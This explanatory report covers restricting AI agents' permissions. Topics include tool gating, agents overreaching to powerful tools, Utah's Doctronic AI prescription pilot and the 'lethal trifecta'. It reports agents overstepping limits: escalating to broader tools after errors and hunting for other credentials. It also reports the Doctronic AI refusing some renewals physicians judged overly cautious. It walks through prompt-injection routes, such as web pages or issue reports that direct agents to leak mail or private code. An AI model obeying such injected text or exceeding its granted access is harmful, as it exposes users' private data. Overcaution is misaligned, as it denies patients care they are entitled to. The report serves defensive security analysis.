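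### Lists that change during a task

Progent's rules change as the agent works. Other systems also grant a permission only for the step that needs it. AgenTRIM, by Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), checks tool interfaces before the agent runs and filters the available tools at each step, according to the review by Surapani and colleagues. Its developers also tested it on AgentDojo.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a stricter version called risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, *R*, the facts it produces, a risk level, and any facts that must authorize its use, *α*. If *s* is the set of facts established so far, a risky tool can become available only when:

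*R* ⊆ *s* and *α* ⊆ *s*

To be available, a tool must also be the next step in the plan for reaching the user's goal. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent starts with tools for searching and reading mail. The tool for sending mail becomes available only after a trusted step has identified the recipient. If the user had asked only for a summary, the agent would never get the sending tool.

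To choose a route, the system adds up the cost of its steps and a penalty for risk:

score = Σ *c* + *λ* Σ risk

Here *c* is the cost of a step, and the risk value is 0 for low-risk tools, 1 for medium-risk tools and 4 for high-risk tools. The setting *λ* determines how long a detour the system will take to avoid a risky tool. When Iyer and Babu set it too low, the system kept planning a shortcut through a risky tool and then blocking it, and half of the tasks that needed authorization failed. At their recommended setting, all tasks succeeded.

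Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark of 100 tools, using a scripted agent that obeyed every injected instruction for which it had the tool. Attacks succeeded every time when all tools were available. They succeeded 75% of the time when the agent had only tools whose required facts were in place, and 25% when it had only tools on the route to the goal. With the authorization gate, none succeeded. Attack success also fell from 25% to zero for each of seven hosted language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, and all seven completed every task that needed authorization.

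As in *Prompts Don't Protect*, zero successful attacks were guaranteed, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent called a tool that the gate had removed. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent bad arguments or misuse of a tool after authorization, which are the routes that remained in Alhindi's test. They also found that the defense fails when an injected instruction can forge an authorization. The contracts also need to be written carefully, since in the benchmark reading an email establishes the approval needed to delete it, which is too permissive for most offices.

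MiniScope, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), addresses the different problem of choosing the smallest sufficient permission. Many online services issue permissions as OAuth scopes, which are named bundles of access that a user grants to a program. Some scopes contain others. For example, permission to read and write files includes permission to read them. MiniScope orders scopes by which ones contain others, then chooses among them using an optimization program with a table of penalties.

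The ordering doesn't always determine which scope to choose. One scope might let the office assistant read all mail, and another might let it read and delete mail in a single folder. Either could be enough for a task, and neither contains the other. Which one counts as "least" privilege then depends on costs that somebody has to set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its optimum is unique.

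### Results on newer models

| Restriction | Agent | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task's functions (Alhindi) | gpt-4o-mini | 48% to 7% | 68% to 58% without an attack, 46% to 43% with one |
| Only the task's functions (Alhindi) | Script run by the attacker | 248 of 249 to 67 of 249 | No figure |
| Rules on arguments (Shi and colleagues) | gpt-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |
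| Rules on arguments (Shi and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% to 0.5% | The same or slightly lower |
| Causal gating (Iyer and Babu) | Script that obeys every injection | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% |

Attack success drops most for agents that are easy to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, already resisted most of AgentDojo's attacks, so Progent had fewer left to block. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with no defense.

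Low success rates for old attacks can understate the risk, however. AutoDojo generates new attacks, and 8.2% of these succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro even with a detector for injected instructions running, a higher rate than the fixed attacks reached without the detector. A model's resistance can therefore weaken when attackers change their wording, but the model still can't call a tool that isn't on its list. This is the main reason to keep a list even for a model that passes the standard tests.

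AutoDojo's results also suggest that a list will be hardest to write when the user's request is vague. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defense, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent and 13.9% of the time when the request was fully specified. A vague request gives an attacker more room to supply the missing details, and it also makes it harder to know which actions to leave off the list.

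### When a stronger tool is also on the list

An agent can use more power than it needs even when nobody is attacking it. An office assistant asked for the time of a meeting could look it up with a calendar reader or with an administrator's tool that searches everyone's mail and files. If both are on the list, the model chooses which to use.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three weaker tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The agent had up to five turns. The researchers made calls to the weaker tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three weaker ones.

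Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Reviewers had discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tools were more powerful, so these are the easy cases. Real tools often overlap, which makes them harder to compare.

Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged choices, 48 followed a failure. It chose a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios at the outset, in 13 more after trying one weaker tool, and in another 35 after trying two. A test with tools that always worked would have missed those 48 choices. A human engineer might also lose patience after two connection errors, which is a reason to keep the powerful tool off the list for people as well as agents.

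Yang and colleagues didn't test what happens when a list blocks a call. A blocked call also reaches the agent as an error, so it could have a similar effect. If it does, narrowing one entry would push the agent toward a broader one. Anthropic's example of an agent that searched for other credentials after an authentication error fits this pattern, but it is a single case.

Ordinary safety training did not stop agents from choosing over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request is evidently a different skill from choosing the weaker of two permitted tools. Written instructions to prefer weaker tools helped, but less so after failures. Training aimed directly at the problem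 greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's rate, to 27.0% of scenarios, with little change in its general abilities, but removing the powerful tools would have reduced the rate to zero.

### Entries that permit more than they seem to

A short list can permit a great deal, so the number of entries is a poor measure of what an agent can do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes experiments with Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, using its four built-in tools. Three read, write and edit files. The fourth runs any command the agent writes, so it can do everything the other three do and much else.

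The same goes for any entry that allows a general-purpose interpreter, a program that runs other programs. "Run Python" permits nearly anything that someone can write in Python, limited only by the sandbox and the rights of the user's account. In the notation above, ⟦*e*⟧ for this entry may include almost everything the author meant to leave out, in which case careful limits on the other entries achieve very little.

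Destinations can be just as broad. A company might permit a code-hosting site because its agent needs to download libraries, but the same site also lets people publish files. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent prepared to share a script through a public service of this kind to get help with debugging. Auto mode blocks this because the user may consider the script confidential. A rule that named only the site would have allowed the upload.

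Credentials can also give an agent more access than its task requires. Alhindi describes an agent that read a public software project's issue reports, one of which told it to copy data from private projects into a public one. The agent followed the instruction, and was able to because its access token covered all the user's projects, though the task needed only one. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, report that MCP tools often hold more authority than they need. They add that separating networks gives limited protection when one agent can reach several MCP servers, because the agent connects them.

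Anthropic had to deal with broad entries when it built auto mode, in which a second model reviews riskier actions in place of the user. Actions that match a user's saved permissions skip this review. Many users had saved very broad permissions for convenience when they were still approving other actions by hand. If those permissions had stayed active, the commands most capable of causing damage would have skipped review.

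When a user enters auto mode, the software therefore drops rules known to allow arbitrary code, such as those that grant unrestricted shell access, let an interpreter run anything, or permit package managers' commands for running scripts. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Commands the dropped rules allowed can still run if the reviewing model approves them, but that model also makes mistakes.

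This was a sensible decision, and it shows how hard broad entries are to find. Anthropic's list of rules to drop is a denylist, and Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete. A program that can run other programs stays on the user's allowlist if nobody at Anthropic thought of it.

### Testing whether an entry is needed

Developers can look for excess permissions by removing permissions and checking whether the agent can still do its work. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this permission-minimality testing in *Aletheia*. They built it to examine the instruction files that software projects give coding agents, because an attacker can hide requests in these files.

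Aletheia first uses a language model to turn a file's instructions into separate permissions, such as reading a particular archive or contacting a particular server. It runs a coding task with all of them, then reruns it from the same starting point once for each permission, with only that permission removed. A file with *n* permissions therefore takes *n* + 1 runs. If the finished code passes the same tests with and without a permission, the task didn't need it.

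In a test, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files and three of the 85 benign ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per benign file. But every run used the same small task, renaming a function. An agent doesn't need permission to publish a new release for that task but does for some others, so a company would need to test each entry against the range of work its agent does.

Overlapping permissions complicate the test. Suppose an agent may read one file and also the whole folder that contains it. Removing the permission for the file changes nothing, because the folder permission still covers it. The agent will finish the task, but this doesn't show that it could manage without the file. If *L*′ is the list without entry *e*, the access that the test actually removes is:

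⟦*e*⟧ \ *A*(*L*′)

This is the part of ⟦*e*⟧ that no other entry covers. Aletheia draws no conclusion when this set is empty. If a list includes an unrestricted interpreter, this set will be empty or nearly empty for many of the other entries, so developers should deal with the broadest entries first.

A developer also can't safely remove every entry that fails the test, because an agent with two editing tools can work without one of them but not without both. Shi and colleagues make this point and add that a failed run doesn't prove a permission was necessary, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

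### How often developers write a list at all

These methods help only where somebody has written a list. In June 2026, Madatha examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 configuration files for AI agents in 846 of them. Only 31 of those files (0.5%) declared which permissions the agent should have. By comparison, 33% of the files that configure automated build and test jobs, which can also declare permissions, did so.

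The figure of 31 is uncertain. Agent products have no standard way of writing permissions, so Madatha searched for text patterns. The search produced 37 matches, of which 6 were wrong, and it may have missed others. Madatha calls the result indicative only. Developers may also keep permissions in personal settings that they don't publish. The sample came from searches for configuration files, so it represents projects that already use such files, not GitHub as a whole.

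Even if the search found just one in ten declarations, only about 5% of the files would have contained one. Most of these files contain instructions in ordinary language, which the model may not follow. Many are also copies. About 10% of all the configuration files in the study, including those for build jobs, were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories. A developer who copies a file with a permission list gets one that somebody else wrote for a different task.

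## What happened when Utah gave an AI a list of drugs it could renew?

Utah has published a list of what an AI that renews prescriptions may do, though most developers never write such a list for their agents. On January 6, 2026, the state announced that a system built by Doctronic, a health technology company, could renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the country's first state-approved program that lets an AI legally take part in renewal decisions. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan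 to intervene.

The list is part of a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The AI may renew only the 192 drugs on the list. Each entry gives a drug's name, class and one or two uses. Lisinopril, for example, is listed as a cardiovascular drug for hypertension and heart failure. Its entry has no dose, blood test or date for a physician's visit, so it looks more like an agent's "send a message" action than the protocol a pharmacist might follow for the same drug. Much of the pilot's safety therefore depends on the checks around the list.

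### How the AI handles a request

Suppose a patient has no lisinopril refills left and asks Doctronic's website for more. Under the agreement, the request goes through these steps:

1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician.
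4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests. It also checks the patient's other drugs and supplements for harmful interactions.
5. If the renewal seems appropriate, the AI approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.
6. If the case is complex, falls outside guidelines or involves conflicting information, the AI refers it to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

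Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a reporter's test of the site at launch. The system refused to renew a normally eligible prescription and transferred the reporter to a doctor. The reporter had refilled the prescription recently, so the refusal may have been correct.

Some of these steps are much stronger than others. Software can reliably reject a drug that isn't on the list or a supply of more than 90 days, but the assessment in step 4 relies mostly on what the patient tells the AI. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, whereas Doctronic's system can't.

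Physicians were to check the AI's decisions in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician had to review each renewal before the pharmacy received it. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every decision afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The 250-patient threshold applied to all drugs combined, so the AI could have begun renewing blood thinners on its own after a trial of mostly blood-pressure drugs. Axios and Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review 250 renewals in each drug class. The state later changed the contract to set the threshold at 250 prescriptions in each medication group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

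That was a clear improvement, but 250 prescriptions are too few to reveal rare errors. If a share *p* of renewals contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* independent renewals is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, a check of 250 renewals would have a 78% chance of finding none. A medication group could easily pass and still harm patients once many thousands of people used the service.

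### Who wrote the list

Doctronic's clinical team drafted the list with help from Utah pharmacists and doctors, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. Several Utah-licensed physicians or pharmacists then reviewed the list for the state. They recommended removing several riskier drugs, and Doctronic removed them before launch. The state's account doesn't include the names of those drugs or the reasons for each removal.

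Doctronic, the company that wanted to offer renewals, wrote the first draft of the list, whereas hospitals ask clinicians to request new drugs without the manufacturer's help. But Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the company had been "very conservative" and had left out all injectable drugs for safety.

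Some entries don't fit the stated limits. Doctronic's public list excludes injectables "by design", but gives Depo-Provera, an injection, as a brand of medroxyprogesterone. The signed list has only the generic name, which covers both tablets and injections. A hospital formulary can avoid this problem by giving each formulation its own line. The signed list also includes a headache drug containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although Doctronic had proposed to focus on drugs with low abuse potential. Both lists include a cough-and-cold medicine, although the program is for chronic conditions.

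### The medical board asks for a halt

The state's medical board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In an April 20 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the program immediately, pending further discussion. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which the prescriber reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without that assessment, a patient could stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, had told Fortune (2026) in January that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight.

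The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician approved every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a good answer to the claim that patients were already receiving unsupervised renewals, but a weaker one to the board's main worry, because the first phase was meant to prepare for less supervision.

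The state argues for the program on the grounds of access to care. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites estimates that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. A cautious system can also cause harm, because a patient may stop taking a blood-pressure drug if nobody will renew it.

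But those totals cover every reason for missing doses, including cost. Pavelle puts the share due to difficulty getting a prescription at about 30%, including inability to pay. The AI can remove only part of that difficulty, and nobody yet knows how many missed doses it prevents.

### The case for doing without medical records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's system could renew drugs without seeing the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) discusses whether to require one. Surescripts can show which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but a full record may also include blood tests, blood-pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a note that a doctor stopped the drug. For example, a patient who takes an antidepressant might not mention a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which could make the drug inappropriate.

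The office compared three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic obtained the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment, after which Doctronic would keep a record of its own. Option B would have Doctronic recommend one of these steps, but a patient could decline both and give a reason. Option C would change nothing. The office recommended Option B.

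The office's first argument was that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most, including "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". It cited the signed agreement, but the agreement's scope section mentions only controlled substances. The agreement also requires the AI to ask whether the patient has had appropriate laboratory tests, which would be unnecessary if no drug on the list needed them.

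The memorandum gives more reasons for doubt. It describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests to statins, which lower cholesterol. Metformin and five statins are on the list. Later in the memorandum, the office asks for laboratory results before Doctronic renews three drugs that prevent blood clots, and for a blood test near the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic used for high blood pressure.

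The office may have meant only drugs that need frequent blood tests to keep the dose safe. The list leaves out warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, three well-known examples. But if that is all "routine" means, the exclusion is too narrow to support the office's conclusion. Many drugs on the list still need tests, though less often, and a patient who gets every renewal online may go a long time without one.

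The office also acknowledged that missing information generally matters most in chronic disease care, "the same use case the Doctronic pilot targets". An emergency department clinician who lacks the full record can at least examine the patient, but a chatbot can't. Whether a chronic drug is still suitable often depends on what has changed since the last visit. This is consistent with the office's first argument only if the list leaves out chronic drugs whose suitability depends on such changes. It is plausible that allergy pills and vitamins don't depend on them, but much less plausible for drugs that treat heart failure or diabetes.

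The office also supported its recommendation by noting that physicians already reviewed every renewal before the pharmacy received it, although in the second phase they would review it only afterwards. It added that other parts of the health system renew drugs with little information. Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The comparison is partly fair, since it would be odd to demand more of Doctronic than of everyone else. But the pharmacist has the drug on file and may know the patient, as the office recognized. An emergency refill is also meant to cover a gap, while Doctronic offers up to 90 days at a time as a regular service.

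Finally, the office argued that the pilot would produce valuable data, including why patients decline to share their records. This is a good reason to run a supervised trial, but it doesn't make any particular renewal safer.

### Turning drug names into conditions

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about specific drugs on the list. The office responded in the memorandum by proposing that Doctronic remove one drug and document new safeguards for several others:

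| Drug | What the patient's condition must be | Other drugs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms | No renewals for anyone | | |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, to prevent clots | No signs of bleeding, including in the brain; no recent or planned invasive procedure; current laboratory results on file | No recently started aspirin or similar painkiller | First supply of 30 days, physician visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
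| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Blood test on file; physician rechecks salts in the blood and blood pressure | No condition | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill, physician visit at day 90 |
| Prednisone and other corticosteroids, long-term use | Physician checks blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function | No condition | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
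| Corticosteroids, short courses | No automatic renewal | No condition | Each course needs its own active prescription |

The change for apixaban is the easiest to see. Under the signed list, apixaban was simply a permitted drug. Under the proposal, the AI could renew it only if:

*B* = 0 and *K* is current and *V*(*t*) is true

Here *B* is the number of warning signs in the patient's answers, *K* is the set of laboratory results, and *V*(*t*) is true if the patient has had every physician visit due by day *t*. A request for the same drug and dose could be acceptable in March and unacceptable in June. The proposal's fuller rule, *P*(*a*, *x*, *s*, *h*, *g*), adds the patient's state and visit history. For corticosteroids it also adds the purpose, because the same tablet can be used for a short course or for long-term treatment.

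Some of these conditions are easier to enforce than others. Software can check whether a blood test is on file and when the patient last saw a physician. But it has to rely on the patient to report unusual bruising, and a patient who badly wants the drug has a reason to deny it.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Option B. A patient could decline to share a medical record or attend the telehealth appointment, but would still need laboratory results to renew apixaban. The office had in effect decided that some medical information should be compulsory for drugs that prevent clots.

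Writing conditions drug by drug makes it easy to overlook a similar drug. The bleeding questions name clopidogrel but not ticagrelor, another drug on the list that stops platelets from forming clots. The proposal would require a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for hydrochlorothiazide, a closely related diuretic listed both alone and in combinations. The office may have had clinical reasons for these differences, but it didn't give any.

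### What the published results measure

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, whose authors included Pavelle and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. The figures are encouraging for urgent care, but the study did not test renewals of long-term drugs. The medical journal commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards. It also noted the limited evidence before launch and called for independent evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

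Results for the pilot's first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew the other 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of these refusals and called the rest overly cautious.

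Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, including about two that satisfied neither physician. It also turned away about nine patients whom a physician would have been more willing to help. For a new system, being too strict is better than being too lenient, although it undercuts the aim of improving access. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, but the five-month results would then no longer describe the system in use.

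The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small without giving the number of cases. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

A more basic limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention kidney disease, the AI and both physicians could agree on a renewal that the medical record would have ruled out. High agreement is therefore almost no evidence about whether the missing records matter, which is the question the memorandum was meant to settle.

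Evidence about harm is limited but reassuring so far. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" in cases where the AI and clinicians disagreed. An outside team had found potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the danger to typical users. A licensed clinician had to authorize every prescription, so these results don't show how the AI would perform alone.

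In January, the state promised to track whether patients took their drugs more regularly, along with safety, satisfaction and cost. At three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The five-month results covered whether the AI and physicians agreed, but not what happened to patients afterwards.

### Which proposals Utah adopted

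Utah has adopted some of the May proposals. The state's FAQ confirms that flecainide is off the list, along with butalbital, which the memorandum had not mentioned. One undated version of Doctronic's public list still includes flecainide. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, also reports better requirements for medical records and continuity of care, clearer liability terms and "clarification of process on certain drugs".

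That last phrase could refer to the conditions for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone, but it doesn't establish that Doctronic must now have laboratory results before renewing a prescription. The state's summary of contract changes doesn't mention such a requirement either. The office had asked Doctronic to document the safeguards, so the company could have introduced them without a contract change, but no public evidence confirms that it did.

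Doctronic's terms of service had said that the company could not be liable for malpractice and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals, and the state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, but under the 2025 agreement, the state gave up enforcing certain professional conduct rules against a physician whose only role was to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but the physician has less at stake than a pharmacist who makes the decision personally and could lose a license over it.

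The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. Its original term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state, but the state's published answers don't include one. Utah expanded the wider program that month. Three new pilots cover prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first-time prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) says the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review.

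The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, has a much shorter list of drugs and far more conditions. The AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and it must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move past this stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of the mandatory exclusions across hundreds of cases.

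## Why can permitted actions be harmful in combination?

Doctronic's system checks each prescription renewal against the patient's other drugs, but *Bounded Agents* points out that an ordinary allowlist for an agent checks each action without considering earlier ones.

### Three permissions that can leak private mail

The office assistant can read the employee's mail, open outside web pages and send messages, and an employer could reasonably approve each of these actions. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of a supplier's web page, and someone has hidden an instruction in the page to find recent mail about prices and send it to an outside address. If the model opens the page and obeys the instruction, it leaks private mail using only actions on the list.

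In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. When an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it send out the private data. If any one is missing, the attack fails because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out.

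One tool can supply more than one part of a harmful combination. A mailbox holds private data, but strangers can also write to it, so the assistant would be exposed to their text even if it couldn't open web pages. A tool that opens web pages can also send data out, because the address it requests can contain information. Willison adds that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A developer who can fix a leak within one product still can't control what users connect it to.

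Whether a leak happens depends on the model. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, built ten chains of public MCP tools, each covering all three parts of the trifecta, and tried each chain ten times. Nine of the chains leaked data at least once. They then ran one chain with several models. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in at least two of five attempts in every setting, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

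Newer models may resist even better. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison discusses an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company in 2026, in which none of 720 attempts to mislead three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation. Better resistance doesn't change what the list permits, so an office that switches to a weaker model to save money gets the old risk back.

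Data can also leak without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, looks up industry figures online, summarizes both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but the salary data was for internal use only. A model that ignores every hidden instruction could still make this mistake if nobody has told it where salary data may go.

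Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 adversarial tasks, in which restricted data could reach a forbidden destination through a series of plausible calls. Without a defense, the data reached a forbidden destination in 25% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 68% with the older Claude Sonnet 4. The rates for the other three models were in between.

### Calculating what a list makes possible

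Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, shows how to work out such consequences from a set of rules. A rule (*S*, *T*) means that once all the capabilities in *S* are present, those in *T* become available too. Together the rules form a capability hypergraph, a graph whose arrows can start from several items at once instead of only one. This lets an arrow represent a joint requirement.

For the office assistant, let *m* be reading mail, *w* opening outside web pages and *s* sending messages. Three rules are enough to describe the leak:

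- ({*w*}, {*i*}): an agent that opens outside pages can receive an outsider's instructions, *i*.
- ({*m*, *i*}, {*c*}): an agent that can read mail and receives such instructions can collect private mail for the outsider, *c*.
- ({*c*, *s*}, {*ℓ*}): an agent that has collected this mail and can send messages can leak it, *ℓ*.

The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that becomes available from *A* under the rules. To calculate it, one starts with *A*, adds the results of every rule whose requirements are already present, and repeats until nothing changes:

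*C*₀ = *A*

*C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ ∪ ⋃ *T*, over all rules (*S*, *T*) with *S* ⊆ *C*ₖ

For the assistant, the calculation takes three steps:

| Step | Rule that adds something | Capabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | *m*, *w*, *s* |
| 1 | ({*w*}, {*i*}) | *m*, *w*, *s*, *i* |
| 2 | ({*m*, *i*}, {*c*}) | *m*, *w*, *s*, *i*, *c* |
| 3 | ({*c*, *s*}, {*ℓ*}) | *m*, *w*, *s*, *i*, *c*, *ℓ* |

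No rule adds anything more, so the closure of {*m*, *w*, *s*} includes the leak. If the employer removes messaging, the calculation stops at *c*. The agent might then collect mail it has no reason to read, but under these rules the mail stays inside the company. With mail and messaging alone, no rule applies.

A closure shows what could happen, however unlikely. It contains *ℓ* whether the agent's model follows every hidden instruction or has never followed one.

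### When two safe sets make an unsafe one

Let *F* be the set of outcomes that the company wants to rule out. A set of capabilities *A* is safe if its closure contains none of them:

cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅

Spera's central theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, ({*u*₁, *u*₂}, {*f*}). Let *A* = {*u*₁} and *B* = {*u*₂}. Each set lacks one of the rule's two requirements, so cl(*A*) = {*u*₁} and cl(*B*) = {*u*₂}, and both sets are safe. But *A* ∪ *B* = {*u*₁, *u*₂} meets both requirements, so its closure contains *f* and the union is unsafe.

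Two safe sets, *A* and *B*, can be unsafe in combination only if some rule requires more than one capability. If every rule required only one, any forbidden outcome would trace back, rule by rule, to a single starting capability in *A* or *B*, and the set containing it would already have been unsafe.

A reviewer can therefore be right to approve each entry on an allowlist and still approve a dangerous list. Checking the entries one by one means calculating cl({*m*}), cl({*w*}) and cl({*s*}), none of which contains the leak. The same mistake can happen when an entry is added to a list that has already been approved. If an office has approved mail and web pages for its assistant and later approves messaging as a small addition, somebody has to check the new list as a whole.

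Removing entries from a whitelist is safer than adding them. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing a tool can't make a new harm possible. It can still change which of the remaining tools an agent chooses, as in the tests where agents turned to more powerful tools after weaker ones failed.

Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians have long known that rules with joint requirements behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine modest permissions into greater ones. The paper's contribution is applying the idea to agents and their tools. The theorem shows that a pair of lists can be dangerous in combination, but not that any particular pair is, or that dangerous pairs are common.

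### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. Under the three rules above, {*m*, *w*, *s*} is the only one that consists entirely of the assistant's tools. A list is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one minimal unsafe set, so removing one member of each is enough to make the list safe.

Testing a single set *B* is easy. The test calculates the closure of *B*, then the closure of *B* without each of its members in turn. This takes |*B*| + 1 calculations, or four for {*m*, *w*, *s*}, and the running time of each grows roughly in proportion to the size of the rules. Spera classes this test as coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. That can't be right unless P = NP, because this procedure is fast and always gives the answer.

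Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is hard. Suppose a harm requires *n* conditions and the agent has two different tools that can satisfy each one. Any choice of one tool per condition is a minimal unsafe set, so there are at least 2^*n* of them. With 20 conditions and 40 tools, that is at least 1,048,576 sets. When a tool can satisfy several conditions, even finding the smallest unsafe set is hard in general. This is the hitting-set problem of finding the fewest items that include at least one from every group, and no known method solves all large cases quickly.

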